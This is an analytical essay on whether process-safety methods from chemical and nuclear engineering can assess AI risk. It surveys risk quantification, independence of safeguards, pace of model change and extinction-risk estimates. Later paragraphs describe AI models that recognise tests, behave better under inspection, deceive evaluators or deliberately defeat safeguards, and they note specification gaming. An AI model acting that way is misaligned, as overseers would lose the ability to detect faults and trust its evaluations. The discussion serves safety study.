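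Outside review is still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR expects later reviews to have different terms.

Developers have little obligation to quantify risk. The EU's code of practice accepts a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 10 per cent for expressing its risk tolerance partly in numbers and zero for expressing it fully in numbers. The 10 per cent was for mentioning an intention to quantify risks.

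### Attempts to calculate it

The nuclear industry estimates residual risk by *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines fault trees for thousands of possible accidents. According to guidance from the British nuclear regulator, ONR, these estimates are far from exact, and the main benefit of the assessment is that engineers have to examine the whole design systematically.

Researchers have adapted this method to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a framework in which assessors look for hazards, trace how each could harm society, and assign each hazard to a risk band, recording their assumptions as they go. Like a risk matrix, the bands avoid false precision.

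*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives numerical risk estimates from a Delphi study, in which experts usually give estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. The estimates are very uncertain, but experts can use them to see exactly where they disagree. The paper also tests language models as simulated experts, which would make the method cheaper. However, ten simulated experts may provide little more information than one, because language models often make the same errors.

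### Six premises

The case for applying process safety to AI systems depends on six premises:

1. An AI system has a design intent that someone can state.
2. Engineers can list its failures in advance.
3. They can estimate how often the failures happen.
4. They can make the safeguards independent.
5. The system changes slowly enough for people to review the changes.
6. The system does not work against its safeguards.

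**Design intent.** A general-purpose model has no single purpose to depart from, but a company can usually say what it wants from a narrow deployment such as the email agent. Even a precise statement can leave something out. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes a hypothetical AI controller that maximises an oil refinery unit's output without exceeding any equipment limit. It learns that running at the limits produces 1 to 2 per cent more. This breaks no rule, but a sticky valve could then push the unit into danger. The engineers can add a safety margin to the design intent once they think of it, as they would for a human operator who chased output.

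**Listing failures.** *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that many possible harms from advanced AI have neither happened nor been imagined. If the list of outcomes is incomplete, the probabilities of the listed items are a poor guide to the total risk. Chemical engineers have never had complete lists either, as the comparisons of HAZOP with other methods showed, but they can still deal with unforeseen causes by limiting the consequences. The retailer does not need to predict why its agent might issue a bad command if it knows every command the agent can issue. This approach fails for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

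**Failure rates.** No feasible amount of testing can show failure rates as low as aviation requires, and a test result may not hold when the mix of tasks changes. Less extreme rates can be demonstrated. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) points to self-driving cars, for which companies already report crashes and the occasions when the automation hands over control. It proposes estimating the remaining risk from simulations in which situations occur as often as they do on real roads. The retailer can similarly count wrong account closures. Estimates for catastrophes that have never happened rest on expert opinion, because there are no events to count.

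**Independence.** Language models often share errors, even when different companies built them. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a different second system probably improves safety a good deal, but that engineers can rarely prove by how much. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its risk assessment by the company's own model, Claude. Such a review may find mistakes, but it is hardly independent. The best response to shared errors is to use a different kind of safeguard, such as ordinary programs with their own data. These programs can check an email address, but not whether a long piece of research is honest.

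**Pace of change.** A HAZOP of a medium-sized plant takes about 40 meetings, and a supplier may replace a model before a study of that length is finished. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and released new versions on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. But companies choose this pace. The retailer can insist on a fixed version of the model, and a developer can delay a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused releases in November to let its safety measures catch up. Pausing releases does not necessarily slow the development or internal use of new models, where some of the risk arises.

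Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better when it is being inspected. Developers sometimes stage a situation in which a model could gain by deceiving them, and if it does, they have found a fault. The MIRI essay warns that training the model to pass such tests may also teach it to recognise them and deceive more skilfully, which would hide the fault. Anthropic's August report accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

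Security engineers already design for opponents, so the retailer could treat its agent as an attacker who knows every safeguard. The address check would still work if the agent could not alter the program or its data. But the calculated rate would no longer hold, because a hostile agent would deliberately choose the mother and daughter who share an address. Limits on what the agent can do remain useful, but they depend on people foreseeing its options. That becomes doubtful if the agent writes the company's security software or is much more capable than the people who designed the limits.

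The first five premises hold well enough for the email agent, and the retailer can guard against the sixth being false. All six are in doubt for a highly capable agent inside an AI company.

### Where safety engineers disagree

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers have neglected the most important parts of safety engineering. Their example is the research programme Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks one against the other. By their count, this covers only three of the eight steps in the traditional process. The missing steps include hazard analysis, checking that the safety requirements cover every hazard, and the safety case, which they consider the hardest and most likely to go wrong. They accept that a general-purpose model makes these steps difficult, and suggest working through representative uses in detail.

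They also complained in 2024 that company frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Anthropic's later reports partly address this criticism by setting out an explicit argument and describing monitoring and restrictions outside the model. The criticism still applies when a developer tests a model thoroughly without first asking what its customers could use it to damage.

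Some engineers who work on autonomous machines believe that the two fields differ mainly in vocabulary. AI researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system satisfies the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. A safety engineer would call the same problem an incomplete requirement, and the refinery controller fits both descriptions. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a related view, that companies can apply the controls of safety-critical industries to advanced AI with only minor adjustment, but they favour choosing different tools for different kinds of harm. The vocabulary argument is convincing for mistakes and badly written goals, but it does not cover AI systems that might conceal problems from the engineers looking for them.

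The MIRI essay argues that traditional methods "mostly fail" for AI that is smarter than people, because engineers have neither historical data nor detailed models of the causes. It maintains that the standards of mature industries still apply, and that a company that cannot show an operation is safe enough should not begin it. For the chance of human extinction, the essay uses a figure of 5 to 10 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI experts. The physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Second World War that he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. Five per cent is about 17,000 times that limit. The author roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence and a huge research effort might together reduce the risk a thousandfold, which would still leave 50 in a million.

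The survey records opinions, and the essay acknowledges that it compares the total risk from a whole field with the annual risk of single projects and leaves out the benefits of AI. British regulators weigh benefits only when the risk is below the upper limit. The experts would have to have overestimated a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone by a factor of 500 for it to meet even the annual limit of 1 in 10,000 for one member of the public, if the whole risk fell in one year, or by a factor of 10 if it were spread evenly over 50 years. The limit for an accident that killed everyone would presumably be far stricter.

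A refinery that shuts down removes its own hazard, but an AI developer that stops may leave its competitors to build the same thing. Anthropic's policy allows for this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company can declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. No regulator would accept that reasoning from a refinery. The essay proposes dealing with the competitors through an international agreement that would require all of them to stop.
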